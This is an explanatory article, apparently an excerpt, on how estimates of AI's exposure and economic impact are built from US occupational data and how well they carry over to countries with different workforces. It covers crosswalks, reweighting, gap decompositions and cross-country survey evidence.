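# Do estimates of AI's economic impact transfer between countries with different industrial structures?

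## How AI impact estimates are built and carried to another country

Estimates of the economic impact of artificial intelligence (AI) cover how many jobs it will affect and how much it will add to output. Most are based on an exposure score, a number for each occupation that measures how far current AI could do, or help with, its tasks. An occupation with a high score may shrink, grow, or keep the same number of people doing the work differently, so the score is not a forecast of job losses.

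Almost all widely used scores describe American jobs, mostly because of the available data. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, only a few countries, including the United States, Italy and Germany, keep extensive and regularly updated information on what people do in each job. Researchers who want a figure for Ghana or Vietnam therefore usually apply the American scores to that country's workforce. Economists disagree about how much to change when doing this. Some would replace only the number of workers in each occupation. Others would measure the tasks afresh, consider whether AI would work as well there, or start from the country's industries and its rate of adoption.

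### Scoring American occupations

Estimates of AI's economic impact usually start from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers about a thousand occupations, listing the tasks in each and rating the abilities they require. The early 2023 edition contained 19,265 tasks and some two thousand broader "work activities" that recur across jobs. These broader categories can hide considerable differences between jobs. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier, who cashes cheques across a counter, and to an online merchant, who confirms orders by e-mail. AI affects those two jobs quite differently, even within the United States.

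One way of scoring the database is to rate abilities for their overlap with AI, without assessing individual tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans did this in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021) and called the result the AI Occupational Exposure measure, or AIOE. They began with a short list of AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling, for which experts had assessed recent progress. Crowd workers then judged how closely each application related to each human ability in O\*NET, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. These judgments give each ability a value for its overlap with AI. An occupation's score is the average of those values, weighted by O\*NET's ratings of how much each ability matters in the job. According to Seamans's slides for an OECD (2024) webinar, the exercise covered 10 applications, 52 abilities and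 800 occupations. After the release of ChatGPT, they adapted the measure to language models alone in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023).

The other way rates the tasks directly. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked of each task whether access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. The rubric has three main labels:

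- E0, no exposure: the model saves little time, or makes the output worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model on its own halves the time.
- E2, exposure with software: the model alone does not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

From these labels they computed three scores for each occupation. Alpha is the share of tasks with the label E1. Beta adds half the share of E2 tasks, on the reasoning that extra software needs extra investment. Zeta counts E1 and E2 in full. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, would thus have an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.4 and a zeta of 0.6. (In the actual scores, tasks that O\*NET marks as core count double.)

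The researchers applied the rubric themselves, along with annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, also applied it. The average beta across occupations was 0.30 using the human ratings and 0.34 using GPT-4's, and the correlation between the two sets of beta scores was moderate, at 0.59. Beta is the basis for the widely quoted estimate that around 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators knew language models well but had little direct knowledge of most of the occupations, and that the method fails if a list of tasks describes a job poorly. They also note that their US employment data mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy. Leaving out other workers is tolerable for the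 United States, but in many other countries it would exclude a much larger share of the workforce.

Both methods generally score desk work high and manual work low. Rai, in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that both are mostly relabeled measures of how cognitive a job is, unlike a third well-known score, which Webb built from the text of patents. Both also rise with pay. The ILO reports a correlation with wages of 0.54 for the Felten approach and 0.42 for the Eloundou scores. A country with few well-paid desk jobs will therefore show low exposure almost regardless of which of the two a researcher uses.

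### From American codes to a national average

O\*NET classifies occupations with an extended version of the US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). Most other countries use ISCO-08, the ILO's international classification, or a similar national scheme. Researchers link the two with a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one classification to those of another. IBS's *Occupation classifications crosswalks* (2016), a set of instructions and code from a Polish research institute, describes the usual sequence. The researcher trims the O\*NET codes to ordinary SOC codes, then matches those to four-digit ISCO codes. If the local labour survey reports occupations only at three, two or one digits, the researcher averages the values up to that level.

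Each step loses some information. The official table dates from 2012 and links ISCO-08 to the 2010 edition of the American codes, so scores that use the later edition must first be converted to the 2010 codes. Many occupations have no single counterpart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012), the US agency that prepared the table, warned that many of its matches are an obscure or incidental part of the American occupation. The Bureau also observes that existing crosswalks, even between American data sources, give no guidance on how to combine figures when occupations do not match one to one. Researchers therefore devise their own methods, and two careful researchers can get different scores for the same ISCO code.

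The 2012 table generally treats subsistence farming the same as farming for the market, which matters a great deal for poorer countries. A family that grows its own maize gets the score of an American farmer, whose O\*NET tasks are those of a commercial business.

Researchers handle imperfect matches between occupation codes in different ways. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe a Danish study of chatbot use that kept only the occupations with a clean match, which narrowed what it could examine. A British study kept the wider set and accepted the assumed equivalences. Lund and colleagues also point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who label and check material for AI systems, often in poorer countries.

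Averaging scores up to coarser occupation codes adds further error, because the standard method takes an unweighted mean. Suppose a two-digit group contains two detailed occupations with scores of 0.7 and 0.1, and 90% of the country's workers in that group are in the second. The unweighted mean is 0.4, but the mean weighted by employment is 0.16. If a survey publishes only one- or two-digit codes, researchers can't tell from it how large the error is.

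With a score for each local code in hand, the last step is a weighted sum:

**E = Σ sᵢ × xᵢ**

Here xᵢ is the American score of occupation i, sᵢ is that occupation's share of employment in the country being studied, and E is that country's average score. Economists call this reweighting because the scores stay fixed and only the weights change.

An invented economy with three occupations illustrates how the sum works. The last column gives the scores a researcher would find by examining the jobs locally instead of borrowing scores from another country.

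| Occupation | US score | US share | Other country's share | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Professional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Farm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The American average is 0.24 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.51. Reweighting gives the other country an average of 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.25, about half as much. An ordinary export uses this figure without further adjustment. Using local scores as well lowers the average to 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.035 = 0.155. In this example, the export overstates the other country's exposure by about 60%, though it correctly shows that the country is less exposed than the United States.

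### Splitting the gap

The whole gap between the two countries, 0.155 − 0.51 = −0.355, divides exactly into three parts. With a prime (′) for the other country's values:

**Gap = Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) xᵢ + Σ sᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)**

The first sum is composition, the part due to people holding different jobs. It totals −0.26, from −0.16 for clerical work, −0.15 for professional work and +0.05 for farming. The second is the within-occupation part, due to the same job title having a different score. It totals −0.17, from −0.06, −0.10 and −0.01 in the same order. The third is the interaction, which is +0.075. It is positive because local scores fall furthest below American ones in clerical and professional work, where the country has few workers, so those shortfalls lower its average less than they would lower America's.

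The size of the within-occupation part depends on which country's employment shares the researcher uses as weights. It is −0.17 with American shares and −0.095 with the other country's, because the second figure includes the interaction. Both figures are correct, but two papers with the same findings will seem to disagree about how much local tasks matter if they use different weights.

Reweighting sets the second and third sums to zero because a researcher with only American scores has no local scores to subtract. The assumption covers the weight given to each task as well as the list of tasks. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024), for instance, averages task ratings into an occupation score, weighting each task by the relevance, importance and frequency that O\*NET records for it. Those weights describe how Americans spend their working time, and they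 remain in the score when it is applied to another country. Several teams have tried to measure how large the within-occupation part is in real countries.

### From exposure to output

Economists commonly use Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting, to convert exposure scores into productivity estimates. According to the theorem, a small improvement in one activity in an efficient economy raises total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a combined unit of labour and capital, by the size of the improvement times that activity's weight in the economy. If tasks that make up a tenth of output become 5% cheaper to perform, TFP rises by about 0.5%. The result is exact only for small changes.

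Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, applied this to the United States. The gain equals the share of output from tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. For the first factor Acemoglu took from the Eloundou scores that about 19.9% of tasks were exposed, and from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues that automation would pay in 23% of such tasks. Together these give about 4.6%. For the second factor Acemoglu used a saving of 14.4%. The product is

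**0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066**

or about 0.66% more TFP, spread over ten years. That is less than 0.07% a year.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since its inputs reflect the models and experiments of 2023 and shortly before. Critics disputed its scope from the start. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effect but omits the most important channels. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because the product above doesn't account for new kinds of goods or faster research. The formula is still the usual way to get from exposure to output, and it shows which assumptions are needed to apply an estimate to another country.

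In the invented economy, a researcher who scaled Acemoglu's result by relative exposure would estimate a productivity gain of about 0.32% by reweighting the American scores, or 0.20% with the local scores. Both estimates keep the American values of 23% and 14.4%. But whether automation is profitable depends on the wage it saves, so fewer tasks will be worth automating where clerks earn little. Hulten's theorem also calls for weighting by shares of output, while exposure averages normally use shares of employment. A farming sector that employs 70% of workers usually produces much less than 70% of output. If the three occupations produced 20%, 40% and 40% of output, the average exposure with American scores would be 0.40 instead of 0.25. The employment-weighted average describes workers' exposure and is the wrong input for a productivity calculation.

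### What might transfer

Discussions of whether an estimate "transfers" to another country conflate the level of exposure, the ranking of occupations, and the effect on jobs or output, but one of these can transfer without the others.

The level is the hardest to carry over. If local conditions lowered every score by the same proportion, the numbers for two countries would both be wrong, but the ratio between them would still be right. If local conditions lowered every score by a fixed amount, or by a different amount in each occupation as in the example above, the ratio would be wrong too.

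To decide which workers to offer training first, a ministry needs only the ranking. Some direct evidence indicates that the broad ranking holds in at least one very different economy. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used language models to score the content of Chinese job advertisements and arranged the results by American occupation code. The scores correlate strongly with the AIOE, at 0.79, though this leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. Peasant farming and street trade also hardly appear in job advertisements. If Rai is right that the scores mostly track cognitive content, the correlation is less surprising, since accounting is desk work in both Shanghai and Chicago.

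Estimating AI's effect on jobs or output takes much more than an exposure score, even within the United States. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI and jobs* that exposure measures cover whether automation is feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely and how fast it is. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Anthropic thinks the rating is right but had not observed anyone using Claude for this task. Legal constraints, the need for particular software and the need for a person to check the result can all limit the use of AI for a feasible task, and they all vary between countries.

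### Raters that disagree

Some of the uncertainty in exposure scores exists before they are applied outside the United States. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models to rate tasks, and the scores depend on which model they use. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the Eloundou rubric to identical task descriptions using three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5). Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference, and agreement on task labels was as low as 57%.

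Sources differ on what the 14% to 51% range measures. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, describes it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which covers the same research, describes it as the share of the average job's tasks and puts the share of "high risk" occupations at 3% to 51%. The paper's abstract refers to mean exposure, which fits the Northwestern version.

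The choice of rater also changed conclusions about employment. When Yin and colleagues linked the scores to county data, one model's ratings implied a significant fall in employment and another's implied a rise too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The spread between raters, 0.37, is also larger than the gap between the two economies in the worked example. If the estimates for two countries rely on different models, the apparent difference between the countries may therefore come entirely from the models.

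How much the ranking of occupations depends on the model is less settled. In the Northwestern University account, Yin describes the models' rankings as barely correlated and gives the example of accountants, whom Claude rates as highly exposed and Gemini as much less so. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found close agreement among three more recent models, which rated all O\*NET tasks for how feasible it would be to train an AI on them. The main model's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those from each of the other two, though average levels still differed somewhat, at 33.1 for one model and about 29 for the others. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) reported intermediate results. Two models from the same company correlated at 0.73 across occupations, while models from different companies correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 on a small set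 of tasks.

The design of the rubric probably explains much of the contrast. Eloundou's raters must decide whether a task clears a 50% threshold, so a slight difference in optimism can change a label from no exposure to full exposure. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink average eight ratings on a ten-point scale, which smooths out such differences. They also start by giving zero to any task that needs a physical body, which is easy for the models to judge and removes 44% of tasks. Much of the 0.97 therefore reflects agreement about which jobs are manual, such as dishwashing and stonemasonry. This is consistent with Lund and colleagues' finding, based on Yin's data, that ratings are stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work and least stable for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with manual tasks. The choice of rater therefore seems unlikely to change the contrast between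 farm and office work, which drives most comparisons of rich and poor countries, but it could change finer distinctions among managers and professionals.

### Scores that age

The Felten measure dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Raters using the Eloundou rubric had to consider models like those available through ChatGPT at the time, which included the GPT-3.5 family but not GPT-4. An early GPT-4 was one of the raters. Researchers still use both measures. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses Eloundou's GPT-4 ratings as its main measure and the Felten measure as its second. Lund and colleagues estimate that the leading models' results on a combined index of capability tests rose by about 26% between the original scoring and mid-2026. That rise can't be converted into a number of tasks, but it does mean that the older ratings err towards understating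 exposure, since work that raters marked E0 in 2023 because the models were too weak may no longer deserve the label.

Some evidence suggests that the old ratings still identify roughly the right tasks. Anthropic found that 97% of the tasks it had observed people using Claude for fall into categories that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, with a beta of 0.5 or 1. But those two values cover a very large part of office work, so this is not a hard test to pass. It also doesn't show whether a task rated 0.5 three years ago should now be rated 1.

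A researcher who replaces GPT-4's task ratings with a newer model's changes both the technology being rated and the model rating it, and cannot separate their effects on the scores. Colombo and colleagues expected newer models to assign higher scores as AI improved, so that repeating the exercise would track progress. But in Yin's comparison, as reported in the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, Gemini produced the lowest estimate and Claude the highest, and progress cannot explain that gap because the two models belong to much the same generation.

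Beta is also hard to carry to another country because it gives half weight to tasks for which someone would first have to build software around the model, and that software may not be built everywhere at the same time. As developers build it, the half weight should move towards one, and beta towards zeta. On GPT-4's ratings, the average would rise from 0.34 to 0.55 with no change in the tasks or their labels. If developers have built an AI tool for one country's tax forms and accounting packages but not for another's, the half weight is out of date only for bookkeepers in the first country.

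## The case for one set of scores with local employment weights

Many economists who apply exposure scores to other countries give each occupation the same score everywhere and change only the employment weights. They know that tasks, software and laws differ between countries, but they have both principled and practical reasons for keeping the scores the same.

### The argument for a single yardstick

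The argument in principle is that exposure describes the technology, which is much the same everywhere. A model that can draft a routine letter for a clerk in Warsaw can draft one for a clerk in Lima. The clerk in Lima may lack a computer or have an employer who forbids chatbots, but neither changes what the model can do. A score that combined the model's capability with local conditions would also be hard to interpret, since a low value could mean weak AI, missing equipment or a strict law. *Generative AI and Jobs*, the ILO's exposure index (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), therefore rates technical feasibility and leaves aside each country's circumstances.

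ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, divides work into 436 detailed occupations and describes the tasks in each, so statistical offices in Nairobi and Oslo can assign codes from the same manual. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues accept that tasks can vary considerably between countries, especially developing ones, but they regard the ISCO task lists as a simple common denominator.

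The ILO has reasonably reliable employment figures by occupation for 141 countries, but very few countries keep their own task data, so most would have no scores unless they borrowed them. Using one set of scores also keeps disagreements between raters from distorting comparisons between countries, because a rater's mistake about clerks at least applies to clerks everywhere.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, give another reason to use one set of scores when employment data are coarse. Their data have only 40 occupation groups, one of which includes both lawyers and musicians. They suggest that differences between occupations within a group may matter more than differences in how people do the same occupation in different countries. If so, adjusting the scores for local tasks would correct the smaller of two errors. They don't test this, and the argument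 doesn't apply to researchers who have detailed occupation codes.

### What reweighting finds

*The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a World Bank study by Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025), applies this method to labour surveys from 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. It rescales the Felten scores to run from 0 for dancers to 100 for financial managers, with bus drivers at around 50. The average worker scored 62 in the United States, 49 in upper-middle-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries and 37 in low-income countries. These averages show the order of exposure, but they don't mean that Americans are 1.7 times as exposed as workers in low-income countries, because zero marks the lowest-scoring occupation rather than an absence of exposure. The surveys used four-digit occupation codes, which removes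 much of the error from averaging, but Demombynes and colleagues still expect their figures to overstate exposure in poorer countries.

An earlier International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, by Cazzaniga and colleagues in 2024, reported shares of jobs instead of averages. According to Demombynes and colleagues, it estimated that up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The study also adjusted for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to help workers in exposed jobs instead of replacing them. For example, a judge's work may overlap with AI as much as a clerk's does, but AI is more likely to assist the judge than replace them because few people would accept a verdict from a machine.

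Pizzinelli and colleagues devised this adjustment in 2023, using O\*NET's information on the skill each occupation requires and on its social, ethical and physical setting. They compared the United States, Britain, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, and found that the differences between countries shrank after the adjustment, probably because it lowers professionals' scores most and rich countries have more professionals. But the adjustment, like the scores, is based on American data, even though local law and custom decide whether a person must make the final decision.

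Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues reduced the dependence on American data by working with NASK, a Polish state research institute. Poland's national classification lists 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as ISCO. A sample of 1,640 workers in Poland judged how far generative AI could automate 2,861 of these tasks, with each person rating tasks from their own broad occupational group. Polish and international experts then reviewed the ratings and revised many of them. The team used an AI model to extend the human judgments to the remaining Polish tasks and to the shorter task lists in ISCO. Most of the people whose judgments went into the resulting index of international occupations work in Poland. The index therefore applies one country's experience to others, much as the earlier scores did, though Poland's income lies between those of the richest economies and the emerging ones.

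The ILO-NASK index places exposed occupations in four gradients by their average score and how much the scores vary between tasks. Clerical work scores highest. After weighting by employment, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues found that 34% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income countries fell into one of the four gradients. Worldwide, about one in four jobs did, but only 3.3% of all jobs were in the top gradient.

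Most of the difference between the ILO's 34% and the IMF's 60% comes from their cut-offs. The IMF counted every occupation that scored above the median occupation, while the ILO's four gradients cover only about the top quarter. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, notes that a cut-off at the median of the ILO-NASK index gives shares comparable to the IMF's. The percentage of a country's jobs that "are exposed" therefore means little without the cut-off.

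### How the World Development Report got its figures

The best-known recent figures come from the World Development Report, which puts the share of jobs amenable to automation by generative AI at 14.2% in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. The shares for augmentation, where AI would mainly help the worker, are much closer, at 18.7% and 16.2% according to the World Bank's (2026) announcement of the report. The announcement describes the jobs amenable to automation as "at risk", which is stronger than the report's wording and easier to mistake for a forecast.

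The World Bank produced these figures by reweighting. It counted occupations in any of the four ILO-NASK gradients as exposed and divided them into a high-exposure group, which it treats as candidates for automation, and a medium-exposure group, which it treats as candidates for augmentation. It then applied employment data from 137 countries. The calculations come from *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), which attributes the pattern to differences in occupational structure. The paper's replication files calculate each country's exposure before bringing in internet access and local task content in separate steps, so the four headline figures appear to include neither. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler also argue that fixed scores overstate exposure in developing countries, so they would not defend these figures as a final estimate.

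The automation and augmentation shares add up to 32.9% of jobs in high-income countries and 20.7% in the rest. Automation accounts for 9.7 points of the 12.2-point gap, or about four-fifths. This is roughly what one would expect if the highest-scoring occupations are clerical and poorer countries have few clerks. The World Bank derives both shares from the same exposure scores, whereas the IMF used separate information about whether a person would stay in charge. The World Bank counts a job towards augmentation because AI can do a moderate amount of it, and nobody has measured whether the worker would become more productive.

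### Why the rankings agree

Different sets of scores put countries in almost the same order. Murugan and colleagues calculated employment-weighted averages for 141 countries, first with the ILO-NASK scores and then with the American scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and the two country rankings had a correlation of 0.99. Agreement is lower for individual occupations. The World Bank compared six exposure measures across occupations and found correlations from 0.55 to 0.91, with 0.83 to 0.85 between the ILO-NASK scores and the two Eloundou versions. For the broader two-digit groups, Murugan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95. Disagreements about particular occupations tend to cancel when researchers average the scores, first into groups and then into countries.

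The 0.99 figure shows that the choice between American and Polish scores hardly affects a country's rank. It doesn't show that the scores transfer, because both sets assume that a given occupation is the same everywhere. Both could therefore be wrong about Ghana even if they agreed perfectly.

A better test compares fixed scores with scores made separately for each country. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) has these for 124 countries. In the 91 that could be compared, national exposure based on reweighted Felten scores correlated at 0.74 with the Atlas's own measure, so fixed scores account for a little over half of the variation. Some of the rest may come from different scoring methods, since Felten and colleagues rated abilities years earlier. To isolate the effect of country context, the Atlas also compared its own ratings made with and without that context. The average difference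 for an occupational group in a given country was 0.55 points on a scale from 0 to 3, which is large enough to move many occupations up or down a country's ranking.

The national rankings are stable because a country's reweighted exposure score closely tracks its share of white-collar workers. Murugan and colleagues found that the share of managers, professionals, technicians and clerks explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries, or 96% if sales workers are included. National income explains 77%.

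The size of the gap between countries depends much more on how exposure is measured than their ranking does. The share of employment in white-collar work is more than four times as high in the United States (61%) as in India (14%), yet their average exposure scores are 0.32 and 0.22. The averages are closer because manual jobs have scores that are low but above zero. In Burundi, the least exposed country at 0.14, subsistence farmers, fishers and gatherers account for 69% of total exposure. The ILO's cut-off method leaves out such low scores, which makes the gap between rich and poor countries look larger. The ILO's share of exposed jobs is three times as high in the average rich country as in the average poor one, while the average score in Luxembourg, the most exposed country, is only 2.6 times Burundi's.

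### Does exposure predict which countries use AI?

Data on actual use provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. Murugan and colleagues compared their exposure index with national figures from three companies. Exposure alone explained 77% of the variation in Anthropic's figures for Claude use per working-age person, 81% in OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use per person, and 61% in Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people using any of a list of generative AI tools.

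Rich countries have more desk workers, so income could explain the link between AI exposure and AI use. The table shows the difference in use that the regressions imply between two countries whose exposure differs by 0.10, about the gap between the United States and India.

| Measure of use | Exposure alone | Income held fixed | Income and white-collar share held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use per person (114 countries) | 12 times as high | 2.3 times as high | No detectable difference |
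| ChatGPT ranking (88 countries) | 52 percentile points higher | 18 points higher | No detectable difference |
| Share of people using generative AI (106 countries) | 20 points higher | 12 points higher | No detectable difference |

Exposure still predicts use among countries with the same income, but much less strongly. For Claude and ChatGPT, income alone is a better predictor than exposure alone. Once the regression also includes the white-collar share, exposure adds nothing. The details of the scores may still be useful, because exposure and white-collar share move together so closely that a sample of about a hundred countries can hardly separate them. But nothing in the three data sets supports choosing the index over a count of office workers for this purpose. The company figures also include chatbot use at home, so they are only a rough guide to use at work.

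Differences in exposure are also far too small to predict the differences in use. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT by April 2025, against 0.7% in low-income countries. That is a 36-fold gap, while exposure differs only threefold. The figures count devices instead of people, which probably inflates use in rich countries, but hardly by a factor of ten. They cover only internet users, so differences in internet access can't explain the gap.

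### The same scores in 35 European countries

National averages can't show whether the exposed workers are the ones using AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) examined this using a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, who were asked in face-to-face interviews whether they used AI such as ChatGPT at work. Henseke gave each occupation one exposure score for all 35 countries by applying the Eloundou rubric to PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks people what they do in their jobs. The study therefore directly tests fixed scores, though only within a fairly rich part of the world.

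The scores identified AI users well. Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of jobs used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Each standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 10 percentage point higher probability of use, or 4.9 points after Henseke controlled for education, computer use, employer size, industry and other characteristics. The relationship held in every country except Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo and Romania. Henseke found the same pattern, with slightly less precision, using the original human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which were based on American task lists. This is good evidence that an American ranking of occupations can predict which workers use AI in Europe.

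But the share of workers using AI was at least eight times as high in Luxembourg (about a quarter) as in Bosnia and Herzegovina (under 3%), while Murugan and colleagues put Luxembourg's exposure at only 1.4 times Bosnia's. Portugal and Finland have almost identical exposure (0.314 and 0.309). Yet Henseke found that use was generally highest in northern and western Europe, and that in Portugal even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI.

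AI use is higher in some countries mainly because more workers in exposed occupations have taken it up, and less because it has spread evenly through the workforce. The link between exposure and use was stronger in countries where more workers use a computer almost all the time, with a correlation of 0.88. After Henseke accounted for computer use, the link was stronger in countries where more workers receive training, but output per worker made no difference. These are associations across only 35 countries and do not establish causes.

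A group that is more exposed to AI does not necessarily use it more. Murugan and colleagues found women more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. But in Henseke's survey, 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used AI at work. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupation. Changing the employment weights could not reveal this difference, because it occurs within occupations.

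All the European figures date from less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and use has risen a lot since. Henseke cites surveys that put use at work in the United States at 26% in late 2024 and 43% by early 2026. Those European usage levels are out of date, but the ranking of occupations may last longer. Some countries with little use in 2024 may have started later. If so, the link between exposure and use should strengthen there as AI spreads.

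### What the method can be used for

In Europe, the scores are a sound basis for deciding which occupations to focus on first, although ranking them by score was of little use where few people in exposed jobs had started using AI. The evidence is weaker for low-income countries, where no one has checked the scores against individual workers' AI use in a comparable survey.

Reweighting also works for ranking broad groups of countries, such as sub-Saharan Africa and western Europe, but not for measuring the size of the gap between them. The white-collar share would rank them nearly as well and is easier to explain. An exposure index is worth the extra effort when the aim is to find out which occupations or workers account for the difference. It can't rank two countries with similar workforces, as Portugal and Finland illustrate, and it doesn't estimate how many people will use AI.

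National employment weights also miss exposure that reaches a country through its workers abroad. Murugan and colleagues give the example of Tajikistan, which received remittances equal to 48% of its GDP in 2024, mostly from Russia. Tajikistan's own exposure is low, at 0.22, but Russia's is 0.30. When they accounted for where the remittances came from, Tajikistan's figure rose to 0.30. A finance ministry there would learn little about the risk to household incomes from domestic employment weights alone.

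Reweighting gives the exact size of the composition part of the gap between the United States and another country, so a researcher who later measures local tasks can keep that figure and add the other two parts.

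## The case for measuring what workers do in each country

To measure the rest of the gap, researchers need to know what people with the same job title do in different countries. An accountant in Stockholm may spend the day on spreadsheets and e-mail, while one in Accra may spend part of it copying figures by hand and collecting receipts in person. The manager of a chain supermarket reads sales reports and plans staffing, but the manager of a small shop also serves customers and carries stock. Reweighting ignores these differences, so it gives both accountants the same score. Economists who object to this want to measure task content, meaning what workers do and how often, using data from workers in the country they are studying.

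Researchers can use two sets of surveys to measure what workers do in different countries. PIAAC, the OECD survey, covers mostly richer countries and records how often people do various things at work. STEP, a World Bank survey, covers only people in cities in low- and middle-income countries. Its questions are similar, but most allow only a yes or no answer. To compare Ghana with Germany, researchers first have to make the two sets of answers comparable.

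### The same job title, different tasks

Lewandowski and co-authors measured what workers do in each country in 2019, before anyone applied the idea to generative AI. They took questions that appear in both the PIAAC and STEP surveys and converted PIAAC's graded answers to yes or no, choosing the questions and cut-offs that brought American answers closest to O\*NET. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, object that any such rescaling is arbitrary. They also point out that 38% of STEP respondents on average, and 63% in Ghana, did not answer the reading questions.

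Caunedo, Keller and Shin relied instead on questions about computer use, which are identical in both surveys and which almost everyone answered. From PIAAC they estimated how each of seven kinds of task, such as reading or guiding others, varies with computer use across occupations and countries. They then used STEP respondents' answers about computer use to predict the tasks those workers do. Their estimates cover 42 countries and leave out farming.

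Workers in richer countries do more analytical work (reading and thinking creatively) and more work that involves dealing with people. This is partly because richer countries have more managers and professionals, a difference that applying O\*NET scores to each country's mix of occupations would capture. But both kinds of task rise three times as steeply with national income when measured with country-specific data as when measured with O\*NET scores. Income per head that is 2.7 times as high is associated with 0.46 standard deviations more analytical work, of which 0.27 comes from different tasks within occupations and 0.19 from a different mix of occupations. The gap between rich and poor countries is widest for managers, professionals and technicians.

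In a 2021 version of the paper, Caunedo and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure occupational tasks separately for each country. This matters less for ranking occupations by how much of a given task they involve, since the paper's rankings for rich and poor countries had a correlation above 0.95. The paper also cites a 2012 study by Handel, which found that task measures for many European countries resemble O\*NET, the American data. These data can therefore rank occupations well almost anywhere and may describe European jobs adequately. But they don't accurately measure how much analytical work managers and engineers do in poorer countries.

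### From survey answers to an AI score

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, used the same kind of data to adjust the Felten measure of AI exposure, which is based on 52 abilities. No international survey asks workers how much "deductive reasoning" or "near vision" their jobs require, so the researchers chose 18 PIAAC questions as proxies for the abilities. These ask, for example, whether people supervise others, how often they read manuals, and how often they face problems that take at least half an hour to solve.

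They kept 35 of the 52 abilities, dropping those that both overlap little with AI and are hard to predict from the questions. Dropping them hardly matters, since American scores based on the 35 abilities correlate at 0.98 with scores based on all 52.

Next they estimated the link between answers and abilities, using about 4,700 American workers in PIAAC. For every ability, they regressed O\*NET's rating for the worker's occupation on between three and eight of the questions, which gives the number of points that each answer is worth. A worker's AI exposure is

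**AIEᵢ = (1/Yₒ) × Σⱼ Aⱼ × (Σₙ βⱼₙ Qᵢₙ)**

Here Qᵢₙ is worker i's answer to question n, βⱼₙ is the number of points that answer adds for ability j, and Aⱼ is that ability's overlap with AI. Yₒ is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation.

Memorisation, which has an AI overlap of 0.84, is an example. The regression predicts memorisation from three questions. Giving presentations every day adds 0.052, planning one's own activities every day adds 0.093, and using e-mail every day adds 0.072. An office worker who does all three gets 0.217 × 0.84 = 0.18 for memorisation. A bookkeeper who plans her own day but keeps paper accounts, and never sends e-mail or gives a presentation, gets 0.093 × 0.84 = 0.08, even though she may well have to remember more than the office worker.

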